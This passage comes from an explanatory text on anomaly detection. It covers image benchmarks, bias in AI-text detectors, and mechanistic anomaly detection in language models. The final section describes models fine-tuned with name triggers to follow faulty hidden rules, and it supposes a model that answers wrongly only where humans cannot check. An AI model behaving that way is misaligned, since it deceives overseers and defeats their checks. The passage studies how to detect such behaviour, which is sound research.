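Direction instability is the share of held-out classes that do not follow the more common direction of the score, where an AUROC very close to 0.5 counts as having no direction. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the held-out class scored as more normal than the normal images in almost half of the tests. Reversing the score would improve the results for those classes but worsen them for the others. A stronger detector might beat chance on every class, but Ascárate and colleagues argue that it could do so by exploiting quirks of the labelled test. Researchers would still not know whether high or low scores from that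 detector indicate an anomaly of an unknown kind.

The evidence for the leakage measure is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Leakage separates Fashion-MNIST from the other two datasets, but that amounts to little more than two data points. Within Fashion-MNIST, the codes have slightly less leakage than the pixels but seven times as many reversals. Neither representation used class labels, so the figures may not apply to detectors that use a trained classifier's activations.

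Ascárate and colleagues recommend that researchers report leakage and direction instability before using the AUROC from a class-split test as evidence, but they do not reject such tests. When both are high, they would treat the test as a stress test for one arrangement of data. Low leakage makes the AUROC easier to interpret but does not mean a detector will do well.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced a similar reversal to a simpler mistake. The test treated memos as the anomaly in a collection of scanned documents, but the reference set still contained memos, and the AUROC was 0.326. Removing memos from all the training data raised it to 0.911. The leakage measure does not detect this mistake. Balachandran deliberately contaminated 20 test settings and left 32 clean, and leakage distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.52, because the contaminating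 classes formed tidy clusters of their own.

A more useful sign of a faulty pair of datasets was that a simple classifier given the labels could separate the supposed anomalies almost perfectly, while every ordinary detector did badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs and found it in one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the anomaly, which seems hard rather than faulty.

### Training on chosen outliers

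Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using outliers in training as well as testing, a method they named *outlier exposure*. They start with a classifier and continue its training on normal images $x$ with labels $y$, while adding a separate set of outliers $x'$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big].$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The term $H$ is smallest when the classifier gives all classes equal probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The classifier therefore learns to give high probability to the correct class for normal images and similar probabilities to all classes for outliers, and low confidence serves as the anomaly score.

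The training outliers for CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, and the test outliers came from other datasets. Training with the Tiny Images outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100. Exposure to outliers sometimes helped even when the test anomalies were very different. For example, a house-number classifier became better at flagging emojis after exposure to natural photographs.

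The builder now has to choose abnormal examples as well as normal ones, and the abnormal examples can be just as unrepresentative. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 hardly helped as an outlier set for CIFAR-100. Images distorted with noise did not help either, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise.

Training on a narrow choice of anomalies can also do harm. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one type of anomaly. In data on radio spectrum misuse, adding the anomalies raised the detection rate for that type and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but detection of two dissimilar types dropped by over 50%. The harm arose mainly when the training anomalies closely resembled normal data. When tops were the normal clothing, training on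 shirts improved detection of pullovers and left detection of boots no better or worse. Training on sneakers improved detection of other footwear and bags and did little harm to detection of other items.

In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier trained only on blue anomalies treated the colour itself as anomalous and did poorly on anomalies of other colours. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a classifier trained with outlier exposure. This suggests that a broad set of unrelated outliers can be safer than a few genuine anomalies.

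Lee and Kang measured how much of the gain from using outliers comes merely from recognizing a particular dataset. They fitted a linear score to the activations of image classifiers, using normal images and outliers. In the usual procedure, the outliers for fitting and testing come from two halves of the same dataset. In a stricter procedure, they fitted the score using every outlier dataset except one and tested it on that one. The table gives the average AUROC for each procedure and for a simple distance-based score that uses no outliers.

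| Normal data | No outliers used | Same outlier dataset in fitting and test | Test dataset left out of fitting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remained. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than the score that used no outliers.

Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let $\Delta$ be the displacement from the average normal image to the average test outlier, scaled by the covariance as in the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. Leaving out the test dataset then reduces the separation between normal images and outliers, measured in standard deviations, by

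$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

If all outliers lay in the same direction from the normal data, $\cos\theta$ would be 1 and no separation would be lost. For the ImageNet classifiers' activations, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.49, so about half of the separation was specific to the test dataset.

### Comparing methods on an imperfect test

The strongest defence of these benchmarks is that they allow controlled comparisons. Everyone can test detectors on the same images with known answers, which are seldom available in real use. A flaw in the test need not matter if it affects every method equally, because the better method would still rank first even if every AUROC were inflated.

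Some of the evidence supports this. Bitterwolf and colleagues also evaluated detectors on cleaned samples of eleven earlier test sets. Results varied, but the overall conclusions about the methods resembled those from NINCO. A relative of the Mahalanobis distance was among the most consistent methods in their study. Scores from the same family were also the best for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on their much harder images, though sometimes by only two or three points. Lee and Kang found practically no inflation from one common practice, choosing a single constant on the validation dataset that OpenOOD sets aside for the purpose.

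The defence fails for several of these flaws because they favour some methods over others. Contaminated outliers lower the scores of classifiers that recognise more objects. Fitting and testing on the same outlier dataset favours detectors with more freedom to learn its peculiarities. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests, this inflated the AUROC by 0.005 for a detector with one adjustable constant and by 0.073 for the linear score on all the activations. *ICONIC-444* (2026) raises a related concern that pretrained models may already have been trained on images similar to the supposed outliers.

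Even a fair comparison covers only the kinds of anomaly in the test. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ConvNeXt, a common type of image classifier. The detector did well on average on NINCO but flagged none of their plain black images, which a faulty camera could easily produce.

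## Essays known to be human: whose writing sets the standard

Checking who wrote an essay is much harder than checking most image labels, which anyone can do by looking at the picture. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, asked three expert annotators to tell American school essays from AI-written texts that began with the same words. The experts were right 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on Russian texts, mentions a test in which five annotators with daily experience with language models made one error on 300 articles.

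Most schools have no such readers, and many use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers reported using these detectors regularly. The detectors treat human writing as normal and AI writing as the anomaly. Their builders therefore need a reference set of human texts, which they choose by date or source because reading a text cannot establish who wrote it.

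### Perplexity as an anomaly score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how poorly the model predicts a given text. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is then

$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models, so the simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity. The detector's builder sets the threshold so that few texts in a trusted human collection fall below it.

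The threshold therefore depends heavily on the kind of writing in the collection. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the logarithm of perplexity, which they call entropy, for several kinds of Czech text. Human texts from a collection of mostly news and magazines averaged 3.30, and AI-written counterparts averaged 2.14, with standard deviations just under 0.3. If the values follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify only about 2% of each group. But university thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, so the same threshold would flag about 85% of them as AI-written.

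A classifier trained on both human and AI writing can use any feature that separates them, but it still learns what counts as human writing from its training examples. Al Ali and colleagues trained two classifiers on the Czech collection, one that counts words and one that adapts a pretrained neural network. Both had false alarm rates of 1% or less on new human texts from the same collection, but the rates were 80% and 66% on the thesis abstracts.

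A formatting difference between datasets also made the neural classifier seem biased against people learning Czech. It flagged 48% of their essays, compared with 28% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. Of all the datasets, only the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false alarm rate for the children rose to 58%, higher than the rate for the learners.

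### The 2023 study of non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unequal false alarms comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false alarm rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

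Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary caused the false alarms, because the 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the false alarm rate fell to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, perplexity fell and the rate rose to 56.7%.

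ChatGPT had rewritten both sets of essays in this experiment, so the altered essays were no longer purely human. That could explain why the detectors flagged more of the simplified American essays, but not why they flagged fewer of the enriched TOEFL essays. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that vocabulary mattered to these detectors.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence about non-native writers in general, because the essays came from different sources and the writers differed in age and task as well as in first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* considers it a recurring limitation that such studies look for inequality only in attributes of the writer, since the conditions in which people write may also affect the result. Liang and colleagues also examined a more uniform sample, the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning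 conference. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, meaning that their wording was more predictable, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.035). Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

### Why the effect can reverse

Al Ali and colleagues scored the same English essays with a newer language model and again found the TOEFL essays more predictable. The TOEFL essays had an average entropy of 2.50, compared with 2.99 for the American essays (perplexities of about 12 and 20). If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the spread they report, a threshold that flags 5% of the American essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays.

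In Czech, the order was reversed. Essays by learners averaged 3.48 and those by native-speaking schoolchildren 3.19, so a threshold that flags 5% of the children's essays would flag only about 3% of the learners'. Al Ali and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but misspelled or wrongly inflected words make it less predictable, which raises the entropy. Czech has many more word endings than English, so there are more chances to make errors.

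More proficient learners of Czech averaged 2.97, well below the others. A perplexity detector may therefore be more likely to falsely flag learners who make fewer mistakes. *Who Writes What* (2025) warns that a classifier might flag unidiomatic writing because it differs from the classifier's native-speaker examples, and polished writing because it resembles a language model's.

Comparing one writer's text before and after editing removes some of the differences between groups. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, had 135,389 such pairs, mostly academic, from a service whose editors correct manuscripts by non-native speakers. They ran 13 public detectors, at default settings, on the manuscripts. On those from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%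 (a second table in the paper gives a larger fall), so it had no consistent effect across detectors.

Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the data, employs one of the three researchers. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether detectors flag non-native writers more often. A rate of 0% also doesn't prove that a detector is good, since one that never flags anything would have the same rate. But Binoculars, which had that rate, does seem to work, since it reached an AUROC of 0.907 in Stowe and colleagues' test on school essays.

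### Newer detectors

Developers and testing specialists disputed that the 2023 result applied to detectors in general. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, replied that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which it considers too short to assess reliably. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that the 2023 dataset was small and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

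Independent tests show that the leading commercial detectors now raise few false alarms on many kinds of text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of these detectors and an older open-source classifier, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Passages from novels were the longest, averaging 967 words, while Amazon reviews averaged 80.

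| Type of text | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novels | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Résumés | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| News | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Blogs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 51.8% |

These figures come from favourable conditions, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for each type of text, using the same passages they then used to measure its errors. They report that Pangram also did well with thresholds fixed in advance. They did not compare groups of writers. Two University of Chicago centres and a Google research programme funded the work, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest.

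*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides better evidence on non-native writers. It covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. In the three admission cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The study found no evidence that these rates were higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The essays were private, so the detectors' developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

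These results warrant some caution. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, and they chose the two detector settings because they kept false alarms below 1% on the same early applications. Even if all 7,462 applications had come from the early years, 0.8% would be fewer than 60 people, so a moderate difference between groups would be hard to detect. Before the test, the researchers also removed headers, formatting marks and copies of the essay questions, which changed the verdict on 2.7% of all essays, mostly from AI to not AI. A university that submits the original files could get more false alarms.

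On the original TOEFL essays, the gap has narrowed but not closed. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on both sets of essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to entropy, so something other than predictability must explain the remaining gap. On Czech essays, it flagged 2% of those by learners and 1% of those by native-speaking children, a difference that was not significant. The company gave the researchers access to a non-public version, and Czech and European public programmes supported their work.

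These tests suggest that the large gap of 2023 came mainly from the detectors of that time. The best current detectors may have no gap for educated adults writing essays of several hundred words. The tests do not cover short texts or every detector a school might buy.

### Groups hidden by the average

A detector with an overall false alarm rate below 1% can still fail one group badly, because the average can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 23.1% of one group's texts and none of anyone else's. If that group wrote 2% of the test texts, the overall false alarm rate is 0.46%. That would meet the 0.5% limit, the strictest that Jabarian and Imas considered.

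For members of that group, most accusations could be wrong. If a tenth of their essays were AI-written and the detector caught all of them, about two thirds of the flagged essays would still be human-written. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), from Pangram's developer, makes the same point about detectors with high false alarm rates. It reported a false alarm rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai, several times higher than any Originality.ai rate in Jabarian and Imas's test a year later. Originality.ai may have improved, or the difference may come from the choice of human texts.

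The largest comparison of groups is by Stowe and colleagues at Pindrop, a company that sells voice security and deepfake detection. They ran 16 detectors, none of them leading commercial ones, on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by English learners, but the effect was usually small. Race seemed to matter little until they divided the students into smaller groups. Seven detectors were then significantly more likely to flag non-White English learners, and only one was more likely to flag White ones. Part of this difference may be due to sample size, because the data included 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, and a gap of the same size is harder to confirm in a smaller group.

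The detector with the largest gap had an error rate 15 or 16 percentage points higher for non-White learners than for other students. It also did no better than chance on school essays (AUROC 0.477). The most accurate detector (AUROC 0.994) had no significant gap for any of the 16 subgroups. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased, which supports the view that a better detector can reduce the problem, although 16 detectors are too few to establish a rule.

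Test designers seldom record whether writers are autistic. To study this group, Chambers and Kelley ran an old OpenAI detector, trained on GPT-2's output, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. These results are only suggestive, because some posts dated from after ChatGPT's release and forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic. *BAID* (2025), a collection of test texts, adds categories including age, school grade, dialect and formality.

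Testing more groups leaves fewer texts for each one. If a detector flags none of $n$ independent human texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested detectors on 495 human passages. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 3.8%. If the passages were independent, the upper limit for Pangram and GPTZero would be about 0.6%, but they came from only 99 authors, five from each. If false alarms depend mostly on an author's style, the upper limit for the share of authors affected is nearer 3%. Plagramme flagged none of the 29 essays by advanced learners of Czech, which gives an upper limit of about 10%.

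### Text from before ChatGPT

Nearly all these tests use text from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as their trusted data. This cutoff guards well against contamination because few people used earlier language models for ordinary writing. Chambers and Kelley consider 2020 a safer limit because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. One of the admission deadlines in Isley and colleagues' data fell a day after ChatGPT's release, and they reasonably assume that almost nobody used it in time.

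Old text that is public has another weakness, because developers can train their detectors on it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark of writing from before 2022, and found no false alarms. If the developers had already trained on those texts as examples of human writing, the result would show little about how the detectors treat new writers. Outsiders can rarely check, since companies seldom disclose their training data.

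A reference set tied to a fixed date also misses later changes in the texts people submit. Isley and colleagues used a language model to rate the admission essays, with weights based on admissions officers' judgements. Grammar, style and clarity were steady before ChatGPT and improved sharply afterwards, even after adjusting for differences between applicants. By 2025, the improvement was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. The early essays therefore contain errors that are now less common. Errors can make text look more human to some detectors, so a false alarm rate measured on essays from 2020 to 2022 may underestimate the rate for the more polished essays people write today.

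Detectors also flag recent text more often than older text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports no false alarms on published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Plagramme flagged 4 of 100 Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT and 11 of 100 from afterwards, a difference that chance could almost explain. In the admissions data, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay reached 56% in 2025. An increase that large is hard to explain without widespread use of AI, but the smaller increases could come partly from people who wrote without AI but whose style has changed.

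None of these studies can separate AI-written text from changes in people's own writing. That would require recent essays known to be human, and a researcher who used a detector to find them would exclude the human essays that the detector mislabels as AI, a problem known as evaluation circularity. Adding a second detector does not solve this problem. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. The two disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. There was no independent record of who wrote the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

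Many people now write a text themselves and then ask AI to improve the wording. Texts from before ChatGPT cannot represent this kind of writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that after a language model lightly revised the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags count as false alarms depends on the rules of the school or journal. If the rules allow help with language, non-native writers may have the most reason to use it and so be most at risk of being accused.

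Researchers could build a newer reference set by watching people write, but essays written under supervision might differ from those written at home. *Watermarking* avoids the need for human examples. The developer of a language model makes it favour certain words in a hidden pattern, and a detector calculates how likely the pattern is to appear by chance. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that this calculation holds for text by any human writer. But the method only finds text from models whose developers add a watermark. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI has held back such a tool, saying that it could stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, including non-native speakers.

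## Easy questions as trusted data: detecting unusual reasoning inside a language model

A language model's answer does not show how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of a region. It may know the fact, or it may simply pick the region's largest city. That rule is often right, so someone who checks a few answers might never notice it.

In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the builder measures the model's internal processing on trusted examples, and the detector flags outputs that the model produces in some other way. Paul Christiano set out the idea, which he had developed with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may be misleading.

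### The normal reason for an output

ARC illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. It could also predict the same picture because it predicts that a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. ARC plans to collect cases without tampering, explain why the model predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases, and test whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction.

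Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output for an input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On a trusted set $D$, this number varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same causes as the variation on $D$.

Looking for unusual reasoning differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way. In principle, this could avoid much of the harm from selection bias, because an unfamiliar but harmless input would pass as long as the model handled it by a familiar mechanism.

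ARC did not have an adequate definition of "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. The experiments below use simpler substitutes. Most fit an ordinary anomaly score to the model's activations on trusted examples, and treat unusual activations as a sign of unusual reasoning. But activations also reflect the topic, the wording and the answer, so the detector may still respond to any difference between the trusted examples and the new ones.

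### Why the trusted questions are easy

Building a reference set requires deciding on which questions the model reasons normally. People can't observe this directly, but they can check whether an answer is right. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that this limits the trusted examples to questions that are easy for people. The detector is most useful on questions people cannot answer, so the reference set differs by design from the intended use. Collecting more data, as a network operator might do by recording more traffic, can't fill this gap because the missing questions are the ones people can't check.

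Researchers have to imitate this situation with questions whose answers they know, so that they can measure the detector's errors. Mallen and colleagues ranked questions by difficulty, fitted their detector on the easiest quarter and tested it on the hardest quarter. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for addition, by how small the city was for questions about cities, and by the average error of a family of other language models for science questions. They warn against using their models' scores to judge what people find difficult, and cite research in which several reasonable measures of difficulty barely agreed. The gap between the easiest and hardest quarters is therefore only a rough stand-in for the gap between what people can and cannot check.

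The shift from easy to hard questions also makes it harder to choose a threshold, as the night shift did for the company's detector. Suppose normal answers to hard questions score three standard deviations higher on average than normal answers to easy ones, and faulty answers to hard questions score another three higher. The AUROC on hard questions is an excellent 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of the normal easy answers flags about 75% of the normal hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that setting a threshold may be difficult for this reason, and they report only AUROCs.

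A more serious problem is that a model can answer correctly without reasoning normally. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses a mechanism unconnected to the truth, but gives wrong answers only on questions that nobody can check. For example, it might always give whatever answer a human checker would accept. It would answer every easy question correctly, but every trusted example would come from the faulty mechanism, so the detector would learn that mechanism as normal. Their experiments do not cover this case, because their trusted examples come from a mode in which the model does try to answer correctly.

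### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues created that mode by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing a model's training on new examples. They trained models, which they call "quirky", to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, such as yes-or-no questions, to make 96 quirky models. The table gives some of Bob's rules.

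| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Add one to the first digit of the true sum |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words |

Bob's rules often give the right answer. A detector that worked as ARC intended would flag those answers too, because the model reached them using a faulty rule.

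The detector used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Mallen and colleagues trained one at each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. They combined the probes' outputs and calculated each new question's Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy ones. On hard questions, this distance distinguished Bob from Alice with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was almost perfect on most sets where the models had learned to behave very differently for the two names.

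These were strong results for a detector trained without any faulty answers or hard questions. However, every trusted question and every normal test question contained the name Alice, while every anomalous test question contained Bob. A detector could do well just by checking the name, as the crude intrusion detector of 2003 did by checking one byte of an address.

### A stricter version

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to close this loophole by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two fairly small open models. Johnston and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, the research group behind the first quirky models, and Chakraborty was at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

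The trusted questions came from below the 25th percentile of difficulty and used four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from above the 75th percentile and used the other twelve names of each kind. Since Alice's test questions now also contained unfamiliar names, an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of Bob.

Johnston and colleagues compared online and offline detection. An *online* detector has only the trusted data and must judge each new item separately, which is necessary when the first faulty output could do serious damage. An *offline* detector also has the whole test set, but no labels showing which items are anomalous. This suits a user who can collect outputs and look for problems later.

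The best offline score, called *quantum entropy*, first rescales the test data using the covariance of the trusted data. If the two sets are similar, the rescaled test data varies about equally in every direction, so a direction with much more variation is one in which the sets differ. The score combines an item's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average with its distance along the direction of greatest variation.

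The table gives AUROCs averaged over the question sets. The local outlier factor compares how crowded an item's neighbourhood is with how crowded the neighbourhoods of nearby items are. "Estimated effects" measure how much each of the network's attention heads contributes to the choice between yes and no. Attention heads are the components that move information between words.

| Score | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
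|---|---|---:|---:|
| Quantum entropy, activations | offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, estimated effects | online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | online | 0.642 | – |
| Change in answer after rephrasing | online | 0.506 | – |

No online score exceeded 0.852 on Mistral, so quantum entropy had a clear advantage there. Access to test data did not help every method, since two other offline scores averaged 0.828 and 0.778. Quantum entropy's advantage may also depend on the test, because Bob's questions made up a substantial part of the data and all involved the same rule within each set. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the same project, notes that offline detection could lose its advantage if there were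 many kinds of anomalies and each kind appeared only once.

The detectors' performance varied widely between subjects, which the overall averages don't show. On the five kinds of arithmetic, the online detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 across the two models. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for that set. A user who validated a detector only on arithmetic would not have seen this failure coming.

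Trying several detectors would provide little independent checking. Across question sets and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on the same activations, and 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on estimated effects. The lower correlation suggests some independent information, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve detection.

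### What the names revealed

Johnston and colleagues measured how much the single name had helped by running the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral with both versions of the questions. Extra names improved detection only on modular addition (addition in which sums wrap around after reaching 113), and on many other sets they made it much worse. EleutherAI had also tried the earlier detector, which used the outputs of probes. It too did significantly worse with the larger set, although one might expect a probe that predicts answers to ignore names.

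The extra names removed the easiest shortcut but may have left a subtler one. Fine-tuning used all 32 names, and the models had to learn which ones required Bob's rule, so their activations may encode the type of name even when Bob's rule plays no part in the answer. A detector that responded to this would detect the trigger for the faulty reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

Modular addition gives some reason to think this happened. Johnston and colleagues list it among the sets for which Mistral did not learn to behave differently for the two types of name, yet quantum entropy separated Alice's questions from Bob's with an AUROC of 1.000. Mistral may have begun to process Bob's questions differently without much effect on its answers. If it had not, the detector was separating two groups of questions that the model answered the same way.

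The results for questions on which Alice and Bob agree are similarly ambiguous. For Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 on those questions and 0.964 on questions where they disagree. Bob's answer is correct whenever the two agree, so the detector was not just flagging wrong answers. ARC hoped for this result, but a detector that flagged Bob-like names would also succeed on both kinds of question. A test to separate these explanations would need Bob-like names on questions that the model answers by Alice's method.

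### When easy questions share an answer

Choosing trusted questions by difficulty can also select for other features. In SciQ, a set of science questions, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true", while over 99% of the test answers were "false". A detector may rate a correct "false" as more unusual than a wrong "true" because its trusted data contains hardly any "false" answers.

The population questions had the same fault. In Mallen and colleagues' version, each question asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and questions about smaller cities count as harder. The easiest questions are therefore about the largest cities, for which the answer is always yes. Mallen and colleagues left this set out of their anomaly detection results for this reason. Johnston and colleagues kept both sets to see how detectors would perform on them, but described the imbalance as extreme and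 unintended.

The effect on detection varied. On SciQ, quantum entropy scored 0.637 for Mistral and 0.386 for Llama. On the population questions, it scored 1.000 for Mistral, despite the reversal of the answers, and 0.538 for Llama. So an imbalance in the answers does not always ruin a detector, and the low SciQ scores may have other causes, such as Llama's failure to learn Bob's rule on that dataset.

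Plots of Mistral's activations on the population questions suggest why detection could still work there. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the next direction separated easy questions from hard ones. If difficulty had caused the greater variation, a score that follows the main direction might have ranked questions by difficulty instead.

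Balancing the answers in the trusted set would fix this fault, but someone has to think of doing it, and hard questions may differ from easy ones in other ways that nobody has thought to measure.

### Models with nothing to detect

Some models started to overfit, memorising their training questions, before they had learned to treat the two types of name differently. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these models, since a detector cannot find faulty reasoning where there is none. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the resulting average describes performance only when an anomaly exists, and a user with a new model would not know whether it did.

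The published averages do not follow the rule consistently. Llama's 0.791 is an average over ten sets, including SciQ and the hemisphere questions, on which Llama had not learned Bob's rule. Without those two, the average would be about 0.86. The paper's discussion of results also lists a set of sentence pairs as one Llama failed to learn, and removing that set as well raises the average to about 0.90. For Mistral, removing modular addition changes the average only from 0.936 to 0.928.

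Much of the apparent gap between the two models may therefore come from testing the detector on anomalies that Llama did not have. Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may be harder in models trained on more text, and they propose further experiments. The corrected averages weaken the evidence for this trend, although Llama's result on the population questions is still poor.

Including models without the faulty behaviour in the average makes a detector look worse than it is, because an AUROC of 0.5 would be the right result for them. But leaving them out hides that the detector may still separate the two groups on such models, as Mistral's perfect score on modular addition shows.

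### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

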